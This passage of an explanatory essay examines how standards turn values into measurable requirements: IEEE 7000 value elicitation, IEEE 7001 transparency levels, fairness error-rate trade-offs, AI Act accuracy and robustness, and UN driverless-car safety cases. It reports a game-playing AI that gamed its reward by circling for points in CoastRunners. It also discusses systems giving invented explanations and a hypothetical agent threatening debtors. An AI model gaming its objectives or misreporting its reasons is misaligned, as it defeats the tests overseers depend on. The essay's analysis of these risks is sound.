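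This story is weak evidence against lists, because one group read a list without visiting the shop and the other visited the shop without reading a list. A group that did both might have found both values. The case does show that talking to customers can reveal something a list leaves out. A list of principles for AI would also be little help in deciding how a voice assistant should answer someone who says they are sad. In 2017, Amazon's Alexa answered that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while Yandex's Russian assistant replied, "No one said life is a fun event."

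### Grouping and ranking the values

The team sorts the answers into clusters, each centred on a core value, which people want for its own sake. Each cluster also contains value qualities, the particular ways the system could realise or undermine the core value. For the core value of helpfulness, the qualities included quick access to sales assistants, easier orientation in the shop and saved time. A value disposition is a feature that makes a quality possible, such as a big green button in the app that calls an assistant to the customer's location.

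Stakeholders rarely describe a value completely. A customer may object to the shop selling her location data but not think about how long the shop keeps it. The team therefore uses the law and the philosophical literature to fill the gaps in each cluster.

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters by seven criteria:

- Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
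- The organisation does not use people merely as a means.
- Its leaders can take responsibility for the priorities according to their own principles.
- The priorities respect any ethical principles the organisation has published.
- The organisation can commit to them in its business mission.
- They preserve the environment as far as possible.
- The organisation has considered existing ethical guidelines.

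Privacy comes back into consideration at this stage because, although the older customers put helpfulness first, the EU's data protection law and Charter of Fundamental Rights protect privacy, and most published guidelines include it. Spiekermann and Winkler say that privacy might then rank above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the system to comply with the law from the start. The criterion about using people as a means would also raise privacy's rank if the retailer wanted to sell data on its customers' movements to advertisers.

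The lists that the Value Lead kept out of the first discussion return at the ranking stage. This order is sensible because it lets customers raise unexpected concerns before legal requirements are considered. It also prevents a few customers who like the service from giving up everyone's privacy.

Spiekermann and Winkler say the ranking does not treat values as trade-offs. That seems too optimistic for a project with a limited budget, where work on the tenth-ranked value may never start. But good design can sometimes remove a conflict. If the app records a location only after the customer presses the green button, she gets most of the help and gives up much less privacy.

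### Writing the requirement

The team now turns each pair of core value and value quality into an ethical value requirement, a technical or organisational requirement derived from a value that stakeholders hold or that the team's own analysis has identified. Spiekermann and Winkler's sample, on informed consent, says that users should be able to consent easily, with information that is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". Two testers could still disagree about whether a given screen was comprehensible. They recommend adding testable thresholds where possible, and for the retailer the result might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

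> Before the app first records a customer's location, it shall state on one screen who will see the location, why, and for how long. In a test with 40 customers aged 65 or over who have never used the app, at least 36 shall correctly repeat all three facts without help.

A tester can pass or fail an app on this. However, whoever chose 36 decided it was acceptable for four customers in 40 to misunderstand what they had agreed to. IEEE 7000 leaves that decision to the team, so a careless company could follow the procedure and still set a low pass mark.

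Some requirements need no software, such as the retailer employing enough assistants to respond when customers press the help button. For the rest, the team identifies threats, which are things that could prevent the system from meeting each requirement. The team then chooses a control for each threat, and that control becomes a system requirement. For example, if older customers can't read the consent screen, the control might be a minimum text size and a button that reads the text aloud. If an update could silently switch tracking back on, the control might be to block tracking until the customer consents again.

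When the stakes are higher, as in health or security, or when a regulator requires an impact assessment, the team must also estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do. It then chooses stronger controls for the worse threats and records the remaining risk.

The team records all of this in a Value Register. A chain of numbers links the core value of privacy to informed consent, to the requirement about the 40 customers, to the unreadable screen and finally to the text size. Two years later, an engineer who wants to shrink the text can find out why it is so large. An auditor can also trace a missing feature back to the decision to leave it out.

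### Objections to the philosophy

Critics of value sensitive design have argued that it lacks an ethical foundation and so offers no way to distinguish moral values from what stakeholders merely want. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, a 2022 article by Bednar and Spiekermann, responds that the three moral theories can provide that foundation.

Its own results suggest that they do so only partly. When students answered the question from duty ethics, many repeated values that were already popular, and some offered efficiency as a personal principle. The article connects this with Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann, who claimed to have lived by Kant's principles while following the norms of the regime he served. Asking people about duty may prompt them to reflect, but they can still present a business goal as a duty.

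Another objection is that the theories contradict one another, so combining them is incoherent. In *Bridging ethics and technology design*, a doctoral thesis that Spiekermann supervised, Bednar (2023) replies that each theory highlights a different aspect of morality, and that designers can use its basic reasoning without accepting the whole theory. This works well for collecting values, because designers can ask who might get hurt without first settling whether utilitarianism is true.

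It works less well for ranking them. A utilitarian might accept secret tracking if it helped enough customers, whereas a Kantian would object to deceiving even one. The seven criteria are closer to the Kantian view, but Bednar's reply gives no reason why they should be.

The most ambitious philosophical claim comes from Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher. Following his tradition, Spiekermann and Winkler write in their 2020 overview that values exist independently of opinion, much as geometric principles do, and that people become aware of them through feeling. On this view, a chief executive who thinks privacy is outdated is wrong. But when two people feel differently, as the makers of the two voice assistants perhaps did, a design team can't use the theory to determine whose feeling is accurate. The team doesn't need the theory, though, because the clusters, criteria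 and register would work just as well for someone who thinks values are only deeply held preferences.

### What the student experiments measured

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) tested whether the three questions uncover more values than product roadmapping, in which a company plans features around new technology, competitors and presumed customer needs. They recruited 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear, and 35, in 18 teams, on a real telemedicine platform. All the students first drew up a roadmap, then had about six hours of teaching on the three theories and answered the questions.

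The roadmaps contained an average of 5.4 ideas related to values. The ethical questions produced another 17.8, excluding any that a participant had already mentioned. The roadmaps contained no harmful effects, while the questions produced an average of ten. Participants also thought of about five groups of stakeholders beyond the roughly two in their roadmaps.

The direction of these results is believable, but the comparison favors the method. The students were asked for features in one task and for values and harms in the other, so it is unsurprising that the second produced more values and harms. They also all did the tasks in the same order, with extra teaching in between. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order and the student sample. A harder test would give another group the same amount of time and ask only who might benefit or suffer. The utilitarian question, which is similar,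 produced just over half of the new value ideas.

The virtue ethics question uncovered 44 of the 47 character traits that came up across the three products. Students asked, for example, whether patients who can always reach a doctor online will become impatient, and whether a child with a constant digital companion will lose courage. All three questions elicited few environmental concerns, which made up about 1% of the value ideas. The ranking criteria include the environment, but they apply only to concerns that someone has already raised.

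Spiekermann and Winkler report that each "stakeholder" in three case studies named an average of 16 to 19 values, and that the telemedicine case yielded 54 different value violations and 63 positive values. These figures seem to come from the same students as Bednar and Spiekermann's, so they may not be separate support. Bednar and Spiekermann's averages for the three products were 16.1, 18.9 and 19.4, and Spiekermann and Winkler cite a working paper by Bednar and Spiekermann. If the students are the same, the figures measure how many values business-minded students can imagine on behalf of patients, couriers and children, who may have had quite different concerns.

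### Finding harms and then ignoring them

For the thesis, Bednar also asked the students whether they would invest in the product. About 90% of those working on the courier app or the teddy bear said yes after the roadmap. Only about 50% to 60% did after all three ethical questions, so thinking about values seems to have changed some students' minds about these two products.

The telemedicine teams were much less easily deterred from investing. Sixteen of the 18 teams listed harms in answer to every question, yet 15 teams recommended investing in the final, improved design. Six teams recommended investing at every stage. In their explanations, many teams mentioned only the benefits, or ignored the ethical analysis and wrote about revolutionising healthcare. One team found 11 harms and eight benefits when it considered virtues, and justified investing by citing the benefits. The start-up's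 chief executive had presented the platform to the students in person, and Bednar suspects that this persuaded them.

In a follow-up with 31 participants, 68% would have invested in the courier app before an ethical analysis and 32% after it. Roughly nine in ten would have invested once the app included improvements they had suggested. The participants may have solved the problems or may just have trusted their own ideas, and nobody built the improved app to find out which.

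A real project under IEEE 7000 has some protection against this kind of forgetting, because the Value Register records the harm and what the team decided to do about it. The students did only the early part of the procedure, but their behaviour is still a warning for companies, where the people deciding whether to go ahead often have much more to gain than students working for course credit.

### Applying the method to a chatbot

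*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applied the method's vocabulary to a system the public had already used. In early 2024 a large European employment service launched a career-counselling chatbot based on ChatGPT, and users soon complained of false information and biased answers. The researchers, who included Spiekermann, obtained 16,908 conversations from two months. They narrowed these down to 187 in which users had disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness or money trouble, and examined the chatbot's 593 answers in them.

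They identified nine core values, including truthfulness, sensitivity and attentiveness, and 32 ways in which the chatbot fell short of them. About a quarter of the answers were inattentive. The chatbot suggested teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach. It also recommended that an overweight person become a dietician, and assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman.

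This is more useful to a developer than a general complaint that the chatbot is biased, because it suggests a different repair for each failure. Excessive politeness may call for clearer instructions to the model, wrong addresses for a better database, and forgotten facts for better tracking of earlier messages. It also shows why an AI system is harder to design for values than a shopping app. Engineers can put a green button on a screen and know that it will be there tomorrow, but they can't add sensitivity to a language model with the same certainty.

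The study has important gaps. The researchers decided which answers were harmful without asking the users. Their nine values leave out privacy, even though people told the chatbot about their health. This may be because the researchers examined only what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to the data. Reading conversations one at a time is also a poor way to find discrimination, because an answer may look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer a similar user of the other sex received. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already outdated when the study appeared, and the researchers did not test a repaired version.

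### Whether the finished systems are better

These studies show that the method helps people find values and describe failures. None of them compared a finished system designed this way with one designed differently, so they don't show that the method produces better systems. Most of the evidence also comes from people who developed the method or worked closely with those who did. That is common for a new method and doesn't make the findings false, but it means the developers chose what to measure.

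Some companies and organisations have tried the method. The telemedicine start-up had already fixed its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change course. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, was more enthusiastic. He told Spiekermann that the method would change 80% to 85% of how one designs a system and that he would definitely use it again, though a large change to a design is not necessarily an improvement. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, a manager at the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes using the standard on an education project. The consultancy is outside the Vienna research group, but the interviewer represents the standard's publisher.

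The retailer could run a fairer trial by giving two teams the same budget and access to older customers, and asking one to follow IEEE 7000 and the other to hold an ordinary workshop on benefits and harms. It could then install each team's tracker in different branches and have an outsider measure how quickly help arrives, how many customers understand what the shop records about them, and how many switch the tracker off.

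## Writing a requirement that can be measured

The retailer's consent screen was easy to test because a tester can count how many customers repeat three facts correctly. Most values have no such obvious unit. No instrument can directly measure a care robot's transparency, and two honest assessors may calculate a hiring system's fairness differently and reach opposite conclusions.

### Transparency in levels

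IEEE 7001-2021, the finished version of P7001, avoids this problem by dividing transparency into features that a system either has or lacks. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the July 2021 draft, which defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and presented in a form the stakeholder can understand.

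Each of the five stakeholder groups has its own scale, running from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The working group decided to stretch designers. Level 1 is something that a well-designed product already has or could easily add, while some of the higher levels needed techniques that researchers were still developing in 2021. For robots, the scales for users and accident investigators look roughly like this:

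| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visual guide or simulation | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and movements, with times |
| 3 | The robot answers "why did you just do that?" | The log follows a recognised format and includes high-level decisions |
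| 4 | The robot answers "what would you do if...?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Explanations adapt continuously to the user's needs and situation | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

The draft table did not define level 5 for users, so that entry follows the summary in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025). The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that simple recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong in a crash but not why, a gap that level 4 for investigators would fill.

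For the general public and bystanders, level 1 requires a robot to identify itself as a machine. Level 2 adds visible signs of where its sensors are and public information about the data it stores. Safety certifiers first get documents showing how the maker checked the system. At level 3 they also get a simulation of the system, and at higher levels they may get the source code and everything needed to repeat the checks. The scale for lawyers and expert witnesses is mostly about the company. It starts with certified quality management, then adds an ethical risk assessment, processes of ethical governance and, at level 4, complete audit trails for all three.

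An assessor only has to judge whether a feature is demonstrably present, not how good it is. Winfield and colleagues call this a process standard because designers can choose how to provide each feature, though much of what an assessor looks for is in the finished product.

### A teddy bear and a hospital cleaner

They illustrate an assessment with RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs. An ethical risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared, and that nobody could investigate an accident because the bear kept no log. They assume that the maker has since added a log, which earns RoboTED level 2 for investigators. A manual for parents and an interactive guide meet levels 1 and 2 for users. RoboTED gets level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. A toy-safety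 certificate with supporting documents earns level 2 for certifiers, and the risk assessment earns level 2 for lawyers.

A company can also use the scales before it designs anything. The second example is nextVac, a fictional maker of vacuum cleaners that wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes. Its specification requires levels 1 and 2 for both users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. The company also explains why the cleaner need not answer questions (lights and sounds can indicate its few behaviours) or log the reasons for its decisions (it has few behaviours and does not learn). These explanations may be the most useful part of the exercise, because they give a critic in the hospital specific claims to dispute.

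Both products are imaginary, but the standard has guided at least one experiment with a real service robot. In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, the transparent version of the robot gave people more information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a decent manual and no other transparency would qualify. Winfield and colleagues say that claiming compliance alone would be misleading, and that a proper description gives the result for every group. A transparency feature can also be present without achieving its purpose. The RoboTED bear says every morning that it is a robot, but a four-year-old may still believe that it loves her.

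Winikoff and colleagues found a more serious gap at level 3, where a system can answer every "why?" question with an explanation unrelated to its real reasons. They asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit and then to explain its recommendations, and it produced different kinds of explanation better than they expected. But they could not tell whether any of those explanations matched what had determined the recommendations. The draft standard's definition requires honesty, so an invented reason should fail, but an assessor who only checks whether the robot answers will not detect that the reason was invented.

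Winikoff and colleagues' remedy is to ask separately how reliable the explanations are, and they suggest a test. The assessor looks for two situations in which the system behaves differently, although its explanation mentions only features that both situations share. Suppose the invoice agent threatens one debtor but not another, and says it did so because the invoice was 60 days late. If both invoices were 60 days late, the explanation doesn't account for the difference. The test is a good one, although it takes much more work than ticking a box. So far only Winikoff and colleagues have used their scoresheet.

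### Fairness and the arithmetic of errors

Suppose the firm with the unpaid invoices has its agent predict which customers won't pay, and the agent sends each of them a solicitor's letter. The customers belong to two ethnic groups, A and B. The firm wants the agent to treat both groups fairly, and an assessor has to decide whether it does.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out an identity that governs any yes-or-no prediction of this kind:

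> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here the terms mean the following:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who really won't pay.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged customers who really won't pay.
- FNR, the false-negative rate or miss rate, is the share of non-payers whom the agent fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of customers who would have paid but whom the agent flags anyway.

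The identity follows from counting. The agent correctly flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of the non-payers. For each of these, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would have paid. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who would have paid gives the false-positive rate.

Now let the agent be equally precise in both groups, at 0.8, and miss the same share of non-payers, 0.2. If half of group A won't pay, the false-positive rate there is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If a fifth of group B won't pay, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Counting people gives the same answer:

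| Out of 1,000 customers in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Won't pay | 500 | 200 |
| Non-payers flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Non-payers missed | 100 | 40 |
| Would have paid | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| Miss rate | 100/500 = 0.2 | 40/200 = 0.2 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

Among customers who would have paid, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to get a solicitor's letter. The firm can correctly answer that its letters are equally accurate in both groups, because four out of five recipients in each group weren't going to pay.

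Better programming won't resolve this conflict within these limits. If the agent lowered group A's false-positive rate to 5% at the same precision, it could catch only 100 of the 500 non-payers in that group. Raising group B's false-positive rate to 20% instead would send letters to another 120 people who were going to pay, and half the letters in that group would be mistaken. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

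Two measures of fairness conflicted in the case of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally predictive for both groups had to produce different rates of false positives, false negatives or both.

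### Why a standard must name the equality it requires

If a standard only requires systems to be "fair", each maker can pick the measure that its product already satisfies. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that when the makers of a hiring system's components each optimise for a different kind of fairness, the whole system may meet none of them.

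Which equality to require depends on what happens to the people the system flags. When a flag brings a penalty, unequal false-positive rates do direct harm. Chouldechova shows that under a simple policy with two penalty levels, the gap in average penalty between innocent people in the two groups is the difference between the penalties times the difference in false-positive rates. If the solicitor's letter adds a €100 fee, customers in group A who would have paid anyway lose €15 more on average than such customers in group B. But if the flag brings an offer of free debt advice, the people the agent misses lose out, so the miss rate matters more. A doctor shouldn't want equal rates of diagnosis for men and women when the disease is more common in one sex.

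Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that practitioners seldom need exact equality. They found that when base rates differ only moderately between groups, many models can have nearly equal precision, miss rates and false positive rates across groups at once, if small differences are allowed. They confirmed this on five real datasets. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite experiments on 18 datasets that support this finding.

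The identity partly supports them. With base rates of 51% and 39%, letting precision and miss rates differ by four percentage points in the right directions can narrow the gap in false-positive rates to about three points. With the invoice agent's base rates of 50% and 20%, the same allowance still leaves a gap of about 11 points. So the conflict is often milder than the theorem suggests, but a standard that relies on this has to state how large a gap it tolerates, and setting that limit is also a decision about who may be worse off.

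Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that neither the EU's AI Act nor this year's amending regulation specifies how to measure bias, and that both leave the matter to providers, standards bodies and the interpretation of discrimination law. New York City, by contrast, requires employers' hiring tools to be audited by comparing selection rates between groups. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* warns that a tool can satisfy such an audit while other forms of discrimination continue.

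This can happen when a system treats men and women equally, and black and white applicants equally, but still treats black women much worse. Grazioso and colleagues therefore measure combinations of characteristics directly. But the number of combinations grows quickly as characteristics are added, and many combinations contain too few people to estimate an error rate reliably.

### Accuracy and robustness under the AI Act

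The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", where accuracy means roughly how well the system does the job it was made for. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, April 2026) identifies four choices that this requirement leaves open, and uses software for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, to show their consequences.

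The developer has to pick a measure, and overall accuracy is useless when few moles are malignant. If 20 moles in 10,000 are malignant, an app that calls every mole harmless is right 99.8% of the time, a figure that a real app has advertised as its accuracy. The developer must also decide how to balance missed cancers against needless referrals, and a combined score hides which of these errors the app makes. The choice of test images matters too. A set with the right share of women and the right share of black patients may contain hardly any black women, so nobody would notice if the app failed them.

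Finally, someone has to set the pass mark. If the app replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. If it only gives a family doctor a second opinion, a weaker app may still help. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that no single threshold could work for every system the Act covers. The harmonised standard on accuracy and robustness was still a draft in January 2026. The same researchers expect it to set out how providers should select and document their measures, but to leave the hard choices to providers.

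Robustness, the Act's companion requirement, is at least as open to interpretation. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the word means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable, and under what disturbances. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The paper compares two studies of neural networks for medical imaging. One network detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of deliberate tampering, each at three strengths. The other looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on patients at a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Each test suited the risk its developers had in mind, but a network could pass one and fail the other.

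One text therefore can't easily be both general and specific. A clause that covers every high-risk system has to leave out numerical limits and nearly all the disturbances and test images that would let an assessor fail a particular system. The European Commission's research centre has nevertheless asked for a few standards that apply to all sectors and are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible.

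A general standard can require each provider to choose a measure and a threshold, and to justify them in writing. This is useful because an assessor can then challenge those choices. However, the provider still sets its own threshold, as it does under IEEE 7000.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered structure. A general standard would set the terms and principles, standards for particular fields would list the likely disturbances, and a public repository would hold recommended tests that change with the technology. This seems the right structure, but every extra standard needs a committee, and civil society groups already struggle to send people to one.

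### Goodhart's law

Even a precise measure can become unreliable. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to steer the economy. People now state Goodhart's law more generally: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A test score, for example, reflects many things that go with doing well until people start trying to raise it. They then find the easiest way to do so, which may leave out what the score was supposed to indicate.

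In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect good racing. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average about 20% more than human players.

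Volkswagen's engineers chose to cheat, but nobody at OpenAI intended the boat to go in circles. Training the program to maximise the game's score was enough to produce that behaviour. If a standard's test is public and a developer trains a model to score well on it, the model may learn a shortcut that the developer never intended and doesn't notice. Goodhart's law is therefore a stronger objection to numerical standards for AI than to numerical standards for household appliances.

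Standards writers can respond by using several measures. Measuring finishing time as well as points would have exposed the boat's behaviour at once. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting measures separately because a combined score can mask a bad result with a good one. But a developer can train a system against ten measures as well as against one, and there is a mathematical limit to how many fairness measures a system can satisfy together.

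Another response is to word the requirement in terms of the outcome that people care about. An invoice agent can meet a requirement to include "please" just by adding the word, but it is much harder to superficially satisfy a rule that debtors must be able to say afterwards what they owe, how to dispute it and where to get help. However, outcomes can be slow and expensive to observe, and the worst ones appear only after the system is in use.

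Assessors can also use judgement, and refuse a system that meets every numerical target but plainly misses the purpose. An assessor who watched the boat for a minute would have rejected it. Judgement works less well when a system has a slightly higher miss rate for one group of patients, because nobody can see that by watching. It also requires people who understand both the statistics and the hospital, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that regulators and auditors still need to build that expertise.

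### The errors that vague and precise wording invite

One draft of the clause on how hard the invoice agent may press a debtor states that the agent "shall not harass debtors". Another allows it to send at most two messages a week, and none between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m.

Under the vague draft, mistakes are scattered and hard to prove. One assessor will pass an agent that writes every day because its messages are polite, and another will fail it. Even careful people disagree in this way, as did the researchers who scored AI companies on their White House commitments. A firm with good lawyers can defend the lenient reading, while a cautious firm may stop trying to collect money it is owed.

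The precise draft produces consistent mistakes. It passes an agent that sends two threats a week at noon but fails one that sends a third message to confirm that the debtor's payment has arrived. These errors are easier to find and correct because everyone can see what the rule permits. But until someone corrects them, every copy of a widely used agent can exploit the same gap, possibly thousands of times a day.

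Vague wording is therefore better where situations vary too much to list and a competent assessor will look at each case. Rules that compare a driverless car with a competent and careful human driver rely on this reasoning, as do parts of developers' model specifications, the documents that describe how their models should behave. Precise wording is better where the harm is familiar, the measure is hard to fake and many assessors of uneven skill have to apply the requirement.

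A standard can often combine a broad prohibition with a measurable limit. The invoice clause could forbid harassment, require that the agent send no more than two messages a week, and state that keeping to this limit does not by itself show that the agent hasn't harassed anyone. Companies will dislike that last provision, since they look to a standard largely for certainty that they have done enough. But without it, a debtor who gets two threatening messages a week has no grounds for complaint.

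## Producing evidence that the system meets the requirement

Since June 2026, the benchmark in the first international regulations on fully automated driving has been that a driverless car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This rule contains no number for a tester to check, so manufacturers have to find evidence that will convince a regulator that their cars meet it.

### The two UN regulations

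The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted the regulations on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes one as a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement and the other as a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement. The drafters wrote them in parallel so that their technical requirements would match. Having both helps accommodate countries that approve cars differently. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that EU authorities must approve a vehicle before it is sold, whereas manufacturers in the United States certify their own.

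An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must describe the conditions in which the system will drive, including roads, speeds, weather and light. It must also run a safety management system that covers the car's whole life, from development to use on the road, and auditors must inspect that management system.

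The manufacturer must then show that its tests are credible. A simulator can run a thousand near-collisions overnight, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the world. On a test track, the brakes and rain are real, but engineers arrange everything that happens. On public roads, the car encounters real pedestrians, but they seldom do anything dangerous in front of it. The regulations therefore call for all three kinds of test, and authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests if they doubt the results.

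Proposals for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, show how much judgement it takes to produce this evidence. One lists several ways to assess how well tests cover real driving, such as by scenario type or traffic rule, and notes that none is enough alone. Another recommends that the people who test the car should resemble its future users and not all be engineers. A third, on tests of the car's emergency fallback, dropped its references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and instead encourages the manufacturer to justify its own number.

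All this evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Why there is no fixed driving test

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). According to Sidley, the global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no particular technology.

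The drafters probably had several reasons. A fixed test misses situations that nobody listed, and a manufacturer can tune its car to pass, as Volkswagen did. The text also had to work in dozens of countries with different traffic laws and driving habits, and for cars with very different sensors.

The drawback is that manufacturers help define the driver their systems have to match. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposes that each manufacturer should explain how it applies the benchmark, and accepts that there are different ways to do so. Suppose one company assumes that a careful driver brakes 0.75 seconds after seeing a hazard, and another assumes 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the driver who reacts later travels about ten metres further before braking. Both companies might be able to defend their figure, even though the extra distance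 could be enough to hit a child.

Some requirements are still strict, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system). Under the proposed guidance, if a car collides with something during testing, the manufacturer has to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it has fixed the problem. Assessors can also run their own tests, including in conditions outside those the manufacturer declared, which makes it harder to design a car just to pass the tests.

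### A short safety case

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city. Part of its safety case claims that, on streets with a limit of up to 50 km/h and in any weather except snow, a taxi endangers pedestrians no more than a competent and careful driver would. The argument might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the ways in which a taxi could hit a pedestrian | Hazard analysis, crash records, logs from supervised driving | The list omits a hazard, such as a person already lying in the road |
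| The taxi detects pedestrians in time | Track tests with dummies, recordings from the city's streets | All the dummies were the size of adults |
| It slows down where a parked van could hide someone, and stops if someone appears | Thousands of simulated encounters, some repeated on a track | The simulated road has better grip than a wet street |
| It stops safely if a sensor fails | Tests that disable the sensors one at a time | Mud can cover several sensors at once |
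| It drives only in the stated conditions | Tests of the map boundary and the snow detector | Snow starts halfway through a trip |
| The taxis run the software that the company tested | Records of each version | An update changes the braking after the tests |

The last column is the most useful because the company can use it to decide what to do next, such as buying child-sized dummies or spraying mud over all the sensors together. If the company has no answer to a doubt, it can narrow the main claim, for example by keeping the taxis off the road in heavy rain.

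The first sub-claim is the hardest to support, since no test can show that a list of hazards is complete. Small doubts also add up. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 74% sure that all six are true. An outsider also needs to look for doubts, because the company writing the case wants to launch its taxis and so has a reason to stop looking early.

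### How many miles would be enough

A long record of driving the cars without hurting anyone might seem more convincing than an argument. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND research institute, calculates how long it would take to build that record.

Assume that a car has the same small probability p of a fatal failure in every mile, and that the miles are independent. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than p, the company needs enough failure-free miles that a car with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of completing them:

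> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would need to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common, so the same calculation for injuries gives only 3.9 million miles.

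These are minimums for a car that never fails. A single death during testing raises the 275 million miles to about 435 million. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it for deaths, and 161 million for injuries. The human death rate also changes over time. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026) and 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026).

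The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but manufacturers keep updating the software. Strictly, developers would have to start collecting evidence again for each new version. Most of the old evidence is probably still relevant after a small change, but the formula doesn't show how much of it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and that developers would need other methods too. This is a strong argument for safety cases, which can combine several kinds of evidence.

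### Waymo's crash record

Ten years later, Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to the company's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo built the human baseline from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It then raised the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

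The evidence gets thinner as the harm gets worse:

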